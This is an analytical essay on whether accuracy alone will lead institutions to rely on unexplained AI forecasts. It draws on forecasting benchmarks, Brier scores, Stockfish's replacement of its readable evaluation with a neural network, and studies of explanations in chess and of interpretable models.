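# Does accuracy alone decide whether unexplained AI forecasts win out over explained ones?

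## The claim and the terms it uses

A forecast gives the probability of an event, or the future value of a quantity, before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasts have long come from sources as different as weather equations and panels of analysts. An AI forecaster is a more recent kind of source, a system that reads news and data and returns a probability for almost any event a user can define precisely. These systems are now usually built on the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best of them score about as well as very good human forecasters, which makes an older dispute more important, about whether anyone needs to understand a forecast to rely on it.

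One side of that dispute makes the market-selection argument, which holds that competition rewards users of the most accurate forecaster until it displaces the others, whether or not anyone can explain its forecasts. On this view, organisations that act on better forecasts make better decisions and outperform the rest. Firms and governments will therefore use the most accurate forecaster even if nobody can explain its numbers, because they will lose to their competitors if they insist on explanations. Chess engines are the usual example.

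Here, unexplained forecasts will "dominate" if they are the ones used most of the time. This is a factual claim about what people and institutions will do, so someone can believe it and still think it unwise to rely on numbers no one can explain. Similarly, a hospital might be wise to buy the more accurate system but decide not to.

### What counts as an explanation

An unexplained forecast is a probability or predicted value given without reasons its user can follow. An explained forecast comes with a rationale or is produced by a model whose workings its user can follow. Both definitions depend on the user. A short equation may explain a forecast to a statistician but not to a minister, and publishing all of a neural network's billions of parameters doesn't explain its forecast to either of them.

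People use the word "explanation" for several different things. The most familiar is the written rationale, which is the set of reasons, facts and assumptions that someone offers for a forecast. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, obtained a typical one in July 2026 when he asked an AI forecaster from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and answered 7%, citing 212 sources. It reasoned that more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of work on vaccines had failed, that few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness, and that the United States does not track colds well enough to confirm such a fall. A reader who knows something about vaccines can dispute any of these reasons.

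Another kind of explanation is a model simple enough for a reader to follow the whole calculation behind the forecast. For example, good forecasters sometimes estimate a bill's chance of becoming law by multiplying its chances at each committee and vote. If those chances were 80%, 60% and 50%, the forecast would be 24%. A lobbyist who thinks the bill is safer at the middle stage can change 60% to 90% and see the forecast rise to 36%.

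The remaining kind of explanation is an account produced after the fact. A system reaches its number by a process that nobody can follow, and then a separate procedure, or the same system when asked, describes which considerations mattered. That account may be sensible and still be wrong about where the number came from. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the forecast. The multiplied chances in the bill example are faithful by construction. An after-the-fact account may not be faithful, and a written rationale may or may not be, since both people and language models can compose good reasons for a number they chose for other reasons.

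### Calibration and the Brier score

It is hard to judge a single probability right or wrong. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of rain was not necessarily wrong if the day stays dry. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain.

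But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes both miscalibration and this failure to distinguish wet days from dry ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 60% on the two-fifths of days that look threatening and 10% on the others averages 0.15.

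A little algebra shows why forecasters trust this measure. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term (f − p)² is zero only when the forecaster states p, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase the average penalty. The forecaster can't change the term p(1 − p), so even a perfect forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.16 for an event with a true probability of 80%, and 0.25 for one with a true probability of 50%.

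Comparing two forecasters' Brier scores means little unless both answered the same questions. In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, Schwarz (2024) collected figures showing that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, scored 0.11 across all its questions but 0.182 on questions about AI. The scores alone don't show whether its users understood AI less well than other subjects or AI was harder to predict. A forecaster's track record is its scored results on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcomes are known.

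### Five claims inside one argument

Put loosely, the market-selection argument sounds close to a truism. It depends on five claims that can fail separately:

1. An unexplained forecaster is more accurate than any explained rival.
2. Buyers can see that it is.
3. Competition rewards those who use it.
4. People and institutions therefore adopt it.
5. Nothing an explanation adds outweighs the accuracy.

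The claim about accuracy holds only if the unexplained forecaster is more accurate than explained ones, however impressive it is on its own. If an explained forecaster does just as well, a buyer gains nothing by giving up the reasons. The size of the gap matters too. Many buyers would accept a slightly worse Brier score, 0.16 instead of 0.15, if they could see which assumption most affected the forecast.

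Competition can sometimes favor accurate forecasts even when buyers cannot tell which forecasts are accurate. If profit decides which investment funds survive, a fund that follows excellent forecasts will grow at the expense of funds that follow bad ones, even if it does not know that its forecasts are excellent. A foreign ministry does not face this pressure, because no rival ministry can take over its budget by forecasting better. The outcome there depends on whether officials can tell good forecasts from bad and whether they act on the good ones.

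A person can believe in a forecaster's record without acting on its forecasts. Alexander asked the systems of FutureSearch and another startup, Preseen, about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, a goal his own movement was putting money and energy into. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He kept hoping because he thought the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and he admitted how this looked in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust them. He may have been right about the treaty, but a user who can always make an exception for an unwelcome forecast has not really adopted the forecaster.

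### The case for accuracy and the case for reasons

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, made the best-known case for accuracy in a question he posted on Twitter in February 2020. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a "black box" AI surgeon, which could not explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate, and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. If it were banned, about ten fewer patients in every hundred would be cured.

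Hinton's question is persuasive largely because it assumes the claims about accuracy, visibility and the small value of explanations. The patient knows both cure rates and can take them to apply to the case at hand, and no explanation would change the treatment. Hinton also asks about the law, which leaves open what hospitals would buy if the law let them choose.

Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of FutureSearch who had earlier run forecasting events at Google and Metaculus, disagreed. He argued that forecasters' reasons and models are "often more valuable than the final forecasts", and that most of that value goes to waste. One of his examples was a study in which fifty superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, considered the origins of Covid-19. The published analysis listed base rates and scientific evidence among the things they had used, but didn't give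 the specifics. He blamed incentives. A tournament needs thirty or more questions to identify its best forecasters statistically, so entrants do best by getting each answer roughly right and moving on, and they aren't rewarded for writing up what they learned. He wanted published forecasts to include facts that readers can trace to a source, reasons that have held up in argument with someone who disagrees, and models whose inputs readers can change. His company sells roughly this kind of forecast, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

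A commenter under the post defended forecasts that are "just the numbers". Rationales take effort to write, the commenter argued, and people can reasonably defer to numbers with a reliable track record, as they do with weather forecasts and did with the website FiveThirtyEight's election forecasts. Even without a track record, a bare number gives a baseline for noticing shifts of opinion and shows where two people disagree and ought to talk. The commenter also suspected that some of the demand for rationales comes from distrust of the numbers. If so, sceptics given AI-written rationales might just stop complaining that the figures are invented and start complaining that the AI hallucinates.

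Schwarz granted that such numbers interest people but doubted that they help them much, apart from showing shifts. He replied that most people prepare for every election result whatever the odds, while a campaign choosing a running mate or placing its last advertisement needs a model of how voters behave. He said that when he showed senior officials and executives a calibration chart, they would often nod and then ask how they were supposed to use the forecast. This anecdote comes from someone who sells forecasts, though it doesn't flatter them. Neither writer pointed out that a campaign is trying to change the outcome being forecast, which someone carrying an umbrella cannot do.

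Knowing the reasons for a forecast can also improve the estimate, as a FutureSearch employee pointed out in the same discussion. Suppose several analysts each tell a president that there is a 70% chance that a wanted man is in a certain place. If they all rely on one informant, 70% remains the best estimate. If two of them have independent evidence and started from even odds, their combined estimate should be about 84%. The analysts report the same figure in both cases, so the president needs to know what evidence they used.

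Some forecasters who work with AI still think forecasts should come with reasons. In August 2026 Robert de Neufville, who had been working with Preseen, argued in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. He expected AI to meet that need, because it can answer a client's follow-up questions faster and more cheaply than any human panel can.

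### AI forecasters in late 2026

The AI result that drew the most attention came in July 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. It takes some questions automatically from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute found no statistically significant difference between the overall scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind and those of superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

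In March the institute began reporting scores on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* used that scale to report that superforecasters scored 80.3% on market questions and the best AI scored 75.8%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey the institute published in February, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the human score by 2028.

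The July finding has a weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since, a method that grows less reliable with time. It also described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and it planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but its *Not So Fast* makes the fair objection that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better.

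On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The seasonal contest is open to humans and machines, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15%, for a Brier score of 0.72. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner and said he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

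That result could mean that the startups' methods add little, or that much of the final ranking is luck. A season has only about fifty questions, and Alexander noted that only two of the humans who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. The human entrants may not be the best in the world, and a four-month contest cannot test forecasts about events years away.

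Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, who answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points a question. By spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points over 99 questions, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put it at 0.26 for the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Based on these contests, the best humans and the best machines appear about level on short-term questions. Alexander similarly wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to forecasts of a policy's effects or of the distant future.

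These bots also produce written reasoning. Metaculus instructs its own bots to write down the time remaining, the result if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before stating a probability. This reasoning may not fully account for the final number. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring tournament, combines several runs, and Cassi's system has one language model weigh the reasoning of several others, so the final probability may not match any single rationale that went into it.

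Clients can sometimes learn things from a forecast's rationale that its seller might not want them to know. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on American interest-rate decisions, and the system's rationale for the April 2026 meeting showed that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. A client who reads that rationale learns that the forecast may add little to prices anyone can look up.

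Market prices are unexplained forecasts, because they don't include the traders' reasons for their bets. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many of the 527 forecasters listed had improved on that price by 11 August, and found none after allowing for the lucky runs expected among so many. The AI systems trying to beat the market price include some that write out their reasons.

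## What chess engines show

Chess is the market-selection argument's clearest case of experts deferring to a machine. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about thirty questions on where AI was heading. One asked whether people will regularly believe an AI system's answer even when it seems unreasonable, because they assume the system "knows best". As quoted in Manifold's *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"*, Carlini imagined a grandmaster who gets a confusing move from Stockfish, the top chess engine. The grandmaster would wonder "what does it see that I don't?" but would still give Stockfish's move if asked for the best one. Carlini asked whether ordinary people will trust AI systems this way on general tasks, as drivers already trust Google Maps when its route looks too long.

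The analogy is strong because a grandmaster is the person best placed to object to the engine's judgment. He has decades of training and his own view of the position, but he has learned that when he and the engine disagree, he has usually missed something. He would like to know the reason, but he agrees without waiting for it. If an expert does this, a user who knows less has even weaker grounds for insisting on an explanation first.

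### How engines overtook people, alone and in teams

Grandmasters began to defer to engines after a long run of defeats. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in a rematch in 1997. Over the next decade, engines on ordinary computers overtook the best players too. According to the 2026 release note for Stockfish 18, the program is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

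Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which convert a gap in ratings into an expected score. A player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. In a TalkChess forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one poster set Magnus Carlsen's rating of about 2850 against 3500 for a modern engine. At face value, those ratings would give Carlsen about 2% of the points, or one draw in roughly 22 games. The comparison is rough, since engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but nobody thinks the two are close.

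For a time, people could still improve on an engine's play. From 1998 Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer, and online "freestyle" tournaments later let entrants combine people and machines however they liked. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that teams of people and machines did better than even the strongest computers playing alone at a 2005 freestyle tournament. Two American amateurs using three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing and checking their programs.

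In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines, so human judgment had more time to matter. A patient player could steer a game towards positions that the engines of the day handled badly. Such positions became rarer as engines improved, and most games between leading correspondence players now end in draws. This suggests that a player with an engine can seldom add enough to beat another player with an engine, although the draws don't measure the human contribution exactly, because two equally helpful humans would cancel each other out.

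The human contribution should shrink as engines improve, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose an engine errs in 10% of difficult positions, and its human partner corrects 30% of those errors but also replaces 2% of the good moves with bad ones. The partner fixes the move in 3% of positions and spoils it in 1.8%, so the team does slightly better than the engine alone. If a better engine errs in only 2% of positions and the partner is no better than before, he fixes 0.6% and spoils almost 2%, so the engine would do better without him.

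AI forecasters have probably not reached that point, since they performed about as well as the best humans in recent contests. Forecasting in late 2026 therefore looks more like chess in the freestyle years than chess today, and a person who can spot an AI forecaster's mistakes may still improve on its forecasts.

### Stockfish drops its readable evaluation

The best support for the market-selection argument comes from a change inside Stockfish. The two main parts of a chess engine are the search, which looks through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation, which scores how much each position favors one side. The engine plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming both sides choose their best replies. The evaluation is in effect a forecast of who will win.

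For years Stockfish calculated this score with a formula that the release note for version 12 describes as a function of chess concepts "handcrafted by experts". The formula included factors such as how freely the pieces can move, how exposed the king is, and whether a pawn can safely advance to the far side of the board. A programmer could see how much each factor contributed to the score for any position.

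In August 2020 the developers tested a neural network in place of the formula. The network takes basic facts about the position as input, and the developers had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of 92.77 Elo points, with a margin of error of 2.1, in 60,000 games, which means the new version should score about 63% against the old one. Version 12, released the following month, used the network by default. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, estimated that it was about 130 points stronger than version 11, including the effect of other changes to the program.

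The developers kept the old formula in the program for nearly three more years. They thought it might help them find new inputs for the network or improve the search, but it didn't, and they deleted it in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their note on the change, in which they described the formula as probably the best of its class but "unimportant for the engine's strength". It took up roughly a quarter of the code, and by then the engine used it only when one side's extra pieces had nearly decided the game. A repost of the note, *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), has "Elo -2,35" in its title, apparently the change in strength from the deletion.

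Version 16.1, in 2024, was the first full release without the formula. Its developers reported a gain of up to 27 points, but this also reflects a new network design and other work.

Accuracy clearly decided the first step, in 2020, when the network beat the formula by a wide margin. In 2023 the developers deleted the formula, accepting a tiny loss of strength so that they no longer had to maintain its code. The reasons they gave concerned strength and upkeep. A buyer of forecasts might drop a readable model in the same way, once a better one leaves little use for it.

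Some users regretted losing the formula. One poster in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* complained that the network is a "blackbox" and that all it offers is "pure strength". The developer of ShashChess, an engine derived from Stockfish, said he would keep the formula because it was useful for teaching. Another poster agreed that there was room for weaker and more adjustable engines, but said that Stockfish wasn't meant to be one. The readable formula therefore remained in a specialist engine after Stockfish dropped it.

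The switch to a neural network mattered less to players than to programmers. Stockfish 14 is at least 400 points ahead of a top engine from 2016, according to its release note, but that older engine was already stronger than any grandmaster and used a hand-written formula. Grandmasters deferred to engines before the network arrived, and most of them had never read the formula. They couldn't have followed the whole calculation anyway, since Stockfish now searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Stockfish's history is good evidence that developers will give up a readable model for a more accurate one, but weaker evidence about whether users will give up explanations they had been relying on.

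In the new design, people still use their ideas about chess to choose some of the network's inputs, while training determines how much each input counts. In version 18 the developers added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. In version 19, also from 2026, they removed the redundant ones and added others for pairs of pawns. The Stockfish project reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points for that release as a whole.

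### Why the five claims hold so easily in chess

Chess meets the conditions of the market-selection argument almost by design. One condition is that the unexplained forecaster is more accurate, which is easy to meet in chess partly because the rules never change. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman by playing against itself, without studying any human games. A computer can generate as many real games of chess as it needs to learn from, but it can't generate real elections or wars. An election forecaster has to learn from a few dozen past cases, in which the parties, the voters and the ways of reaching them kept changing.

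Even in chess, a strong network may depend on conditions staying the same. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They noted that it drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Stockfish plays Chess960 well, so not all engines share this weakness, but superhuman Go programs have also lost to opponents who steered them into unfamiliar positions.

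Chess also involves no chance, so greater skill can keep improving results until both sides play well enough to draw. In forecasting, the uncertainty of the event itself limits accuracy. If an election really is a coin toss, a perfect forecaster scores no better than someone who knows nothing and says 50%. The best forecaster of close elections may therefore never build the kind of lead that made grandmasters defer to Stockfish.

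Buyers can easily see which chess engine is better, because games end quickly and nobody disputes the result. The margin of error in a match shrinks with the square root of the number of games. On the figures from August 2020, about 30 games would have been enough to distinguish the network's lead from luck. Detecting a difference of 2.35 points would take nearly 50,000 games, which the developers can also play. Forecasters are much harder to score on slow questions such as elections and wars. The United States has held only sixty presidential elections, and people may disagree about when a war began or who won it.

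Competition also pushes chess players toward stronger engines quickly. A professional who prepares with a weak engine soon loses rating points to rivals who prepare with a strong one, and switching costs him almost nothing because Stockfish is free. A government that misjudges the risk of a war may not find out for years, and it may not lose power when it does. An election campaign knows at once that it has lost, but it can't tell from a single result whether its forecaster was to blame.

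Engines have taken over only part of chess. People rely on them for analysis and preparation, where they want the best move, but not in the contests themselves, which they hold to see what other people can do. Tournament organisers forbid players to consult engines during a game, and far more people watch grandmasters than watch the stronger machines.

An explanation also has less to add when everyone agrees on the goal. Chess players want to win, so the engine's best move is already a decision, but a minister who is given a 30% chance of war still has to decide whether to evacuate an embassy.

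### The line of play as an explanation

Along with its recommended move and a score, a chess engine usually shows the sequence of moves it predicts for both sides. The user can step through these moves, try a different one at any point and see the engine's response.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) give an example that fits Carlini's question well in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They asked a grandmaster to find White's best move, and he developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero preferred to put the bishop further along the same diagonal, on g5, where a black pawn could attack it at once. In AlphaZero's line, the pawn attacks and the bishop retreats to e3, which seems to waste a move. But the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight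 and a bishop and have the better position, although the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

A player who goes through that line sees the moves the engine calculated. The line contains no words or general principle, but the player can check each step against the rules and his own judgment. It also largely reflects how the engine chose the move, because it comes from the same search. The advice is therefore somewhere between an explained forecast and an unexplained one.

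An election forecaster could offer something similar, such as a candidate's chance of winning the country if she loses a certain state. A forecaster of wars could describe, step by step, how a blockade might lead to fighting. Users can question these accounts but can't test them the way a chess player can test an engine's line, by trying his own move against the engine and learning within minutes why that move fails. No one can observe the same situation both with and without a blockade, so even afterwards people can only argue about what would have happened otherwise.

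Carlini's grandmaster therefore defers to a machine whose advice he can examine. He may trust the confusing move partly because he has looked into many others and found good reasons for them. His behavior is weaker evidence of how someone would respond when given only a probability.

### Whether explanations help chess players

Explanations still have some value in chess, although the research measures whether they help people play better, not whether anyone would pay for them. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, ran an experiment with 60 people who knew the rules of chess but weren't experts. On each of three consecutive days, each person played nine endgames against Stockfish, all winnable in a few moves. The participants had help in the middle three games and played the other six without it, so that the researchers could measure what they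 had learned.

Das and Chernova divided the players at random into four groups:

- One group had no help at all.
- Another saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board.
- A third saw the highlighted move with a written rationale drawn from Stockfish's evaluation.
- The last group had the same help, but its rationales also pointed out captures, checks and checkmates, which the researchers had added from expert knowledge.

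Their program wrote a rationale by breaking the engine's score into its named factors, ranking them by weight and putting the largest into a sentence. It also warned players against any move the engine ranked in the bottom third of those available.

Players who only saw the best move highlighted did not do significantly better in the unaided games than players who had no help. Neither did players whose rationales came from the engine alone. Players with the fuller rationales won significantly more often than both those with no help and those with highlighted moves. They also chose better moves than players with no help, but not significantly better ones than players with highlighted moves.

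These results fit the idea that people learn more from a move if they know the reason for it, but they don't establish that idea. Each group had only about fifteen players, and the two groups with rationales did not differ significantly. The fuller rationales also told players when checkmate was near, which is useful whether or not it explains anything.

Das and Chernova's program could list reasons because the engine's score was a weighted sum of named factors, a kind of evaluation that Stockfish later deleted. They acknowledged that their method would not work for machine learning systems in general. Researchers can still find human ideas inside a neural network, but with more effort. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. In the network that Lomasov and colleagues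 studied, the early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero that human players might not have. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. At each step t of a line, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be written z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a worse one. The researchers looked for a vector v that satisfies

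v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible, so that most of them are zero. Such a vector picks out something that is present more strongly throughout the plan AlphaZero preferred. They treated each vector as a candidate concept. They kept it only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Fewer than one candidate in fifty survived both tests.

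They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the lines | Solved afterwards |
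|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Still, the results suggest that experts can learn from a machine's examples when nobody can put the lesson into words. Das and Chernova's beginners got no measurable benefit from seeing the best move without an explanation, but they saw single moves rather than whole lines.

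Both experiments tested people playing without the engine's help, as tournament players must. A professional who memorises an engine's line without understanding it is in trouble as soon as the opponent plays something else. Much of the demand for explanations in chess therefore comes from the rule against using engines during games. A ministry that buys forecasts faces no such rule and can ask for a new forecast whenever something unexpected happens, so it has less need to learn to forecast for itself.

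## How much accuracy a forecaster can gain by not explaining

For an unexplained forecaster of world events to gain the kind of lead that Stockfish's neural network had over its readable formula, events must be predictable enough for one forecaster to do clearly better than the rest, and giving reasons must reduce accuracy. People who study forecasting disagree about both conditions.

### How predictable world events are

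The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trained people already forecast about as well as anyone can. They attributed most of the remaining error to chance in the events themselves, which they called "irreducible error". They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They were unsure how much to allow for known human faults such as poor calibration, so an AI that outperformed people only by being better calibrated might not contradict their prediction.

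In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post in his newsletter AGI Friday, Daniel Reeves compared most of the predictions people care about to predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things but only slightly better at forecasting. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that he sees about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

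Much of their disagreement is about how to read a study that Reeves co-wrote. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared market prices with very simple statistical models. Their football model used three numbers, which were the home side's usual 58% chance of winning and each team's share of wins over its last 16 games:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share − visitors' share) / 2.

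If the home team has won 75% of its recent games and the visitors 50%, the model gives the home team about a 70% chance. For films, the model used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opened. The researchers also included a baseline that always made the same forecast. The table gives root mean squared errors, which measure the typical size of a miss, so lower is better.

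| What they predicted | Market | Simple model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning margin in football, in points | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Chance of a home win in football | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Chance of a home win in baseball | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A film's opening revenue, on a log scale | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The market's errors were 3% smaller than the simple model's on football margins and 6% smaller on films. Film errors were measured on a log scale, so the market typically missed by a factor of about 1.9 and the model by a factor of 2. An average of football fans' predictions came within 1% of the market. Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts provide nearly all the predictive power in these fields, and that there may be severe limits to prediction in general.

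Alexander considers the same improvement large. Adding which teams were playing and how good they were to the football model reduced its error in predicting the margin by 0.8 points, and the market's error was another 0.4 points lower. He also points out that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even, because nobody would watch a sport with a predictable winner. Film studios don't try to make revenue unpredictable, but the film model already had enough information to distinguish a blockbuster from an independent film, so the market had less room to improve on it.

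Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about sport and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the total. The gap stayed small, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points for two betting markets and 13.5 for the model.

Alexander has better evidence from geopolitics. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. In football, the market's score is about 0.04 better than that. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters do 0.13 better, averaging about 0.12. World events therefore seem easier to predict than football, but this doesn't show how much anyone could improve on the professionals. If the true chances on those questions were all 14% or 86%, a perfect forecaster would also average 0.12, and the professionals could not improve. If the true chances were all 5% or 95%, a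 perfect forecaster would average less than 0.05. Nobody can observe the true chances, so the professionals' scores are compatible with either possibility.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that AI had matched superforecasters, but this doesn't settle the matter, since both sides expected AI to get at least that far. Dominus found that no forecaster on ForecastBench reliably beats the market price, which suggests a low ceiling. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a founder who claimed that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If that is true, some prices left a lot of room for improvement. Alexander attributed such profits partly to speed and diligence, however, because an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for a few bad prices. He expected the next year of results to give a good idea of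 who is right, and the next two to be decisive.

He also estimated how far AI might go by comparing it with past advances. He considered events that a prediction market puts at 50% and that then happen. He calculated that AI would give those events 54% on average if it improves on the best humans by as much as the markets of 2010 improved on simple models. It would give them 62% if it improves by as much as chess engines have improved on the best players. He admits that the arithmetic is rough, and forecasting may not resemble chess at all.

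Even the lower figure would be useful. A well-calibrated forecaster could average 54% on those events by assigning 64% to half of the questions where the market probability is 50%, and 36% to the other half. To average 62%, it would assign about 75% and 25%. Reeves's "slightly superhuman" AI may be similar to the AI in Alexander's most cautious estimate.

Whether a lead of that size decides which forecaster people choose depends on what the forecasts are for. Goel and colleagues accepted that small differences can add up in trading, but doubted that a few percentage points would matter in politics or business, where the events are rare and the forecast is only one uncertain part of a decision. A firm considering a new product also has to guess its costs and how its rivals will respond. If forecasters are already close to the ceiling on accuracy, the best ones will end up with similar scores,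 and such a firm will choose among them by price, speed or the quality of their reasons. If the ceiling is far away, one forecaster could build a lead too large for any buyer to ignore, but it might still be an AI that explains its forecasts.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

The football study also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by requiring an explanation. Anyone can follow the three-number model, while a market price comes without reasons, and the difference in accuracy between them was 0.4 points in the margin. The loss could be much larger elsewhere, because the best explanation of an event may be too long for people to follow.

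Suppose protests greatly raise the risk of a coup when the army is divided but hardly change it when the army is united. A model that adds up points for each factor cannot represent this interaction, although a reader could easily follow a rule that mentions both factors. With 30 factors, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three that might interact. A neural network can use as many of these interactions as the data support, and no summary short enough to read would reproduce all its forecasts.

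In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that forecasters gain much accuracy in practice by using models too complex to explain. She argued that on well-prepared data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age, income and criminal record, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones. She reasoned that many different models usually predict about equally well on such data, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to understand.

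Researchers call this collection of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(f) is the average error of a model f, and f* is the most accurate model available, the set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is a difference too small to matter.

Such a set can be large because predictors overlap. A country's income, school enrolment and infant mortality tend to move together, so a model of civil war can rely on any of them and produce similar forecasts. Limited data also make it hard to tell which model is better. If a model gets 70% of 1,000 test cases right, luck could easily have moved that figure by 1.5 points in either direction, so another model that scores 71% may be no better. When chance decides many outcomes, intricate patterns in past cases are often accidents that won't recur, so a complex model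 gains little by fitting them.

This last point connects Rudin's argument to the dispute about predictability. If world events are as noisy as Reeves thinks, the highest achievable accuracy is low, and a readable model can probably get close to it. Opaque models gain most where outcomes follow complex rules and involve little luck, as in chess.

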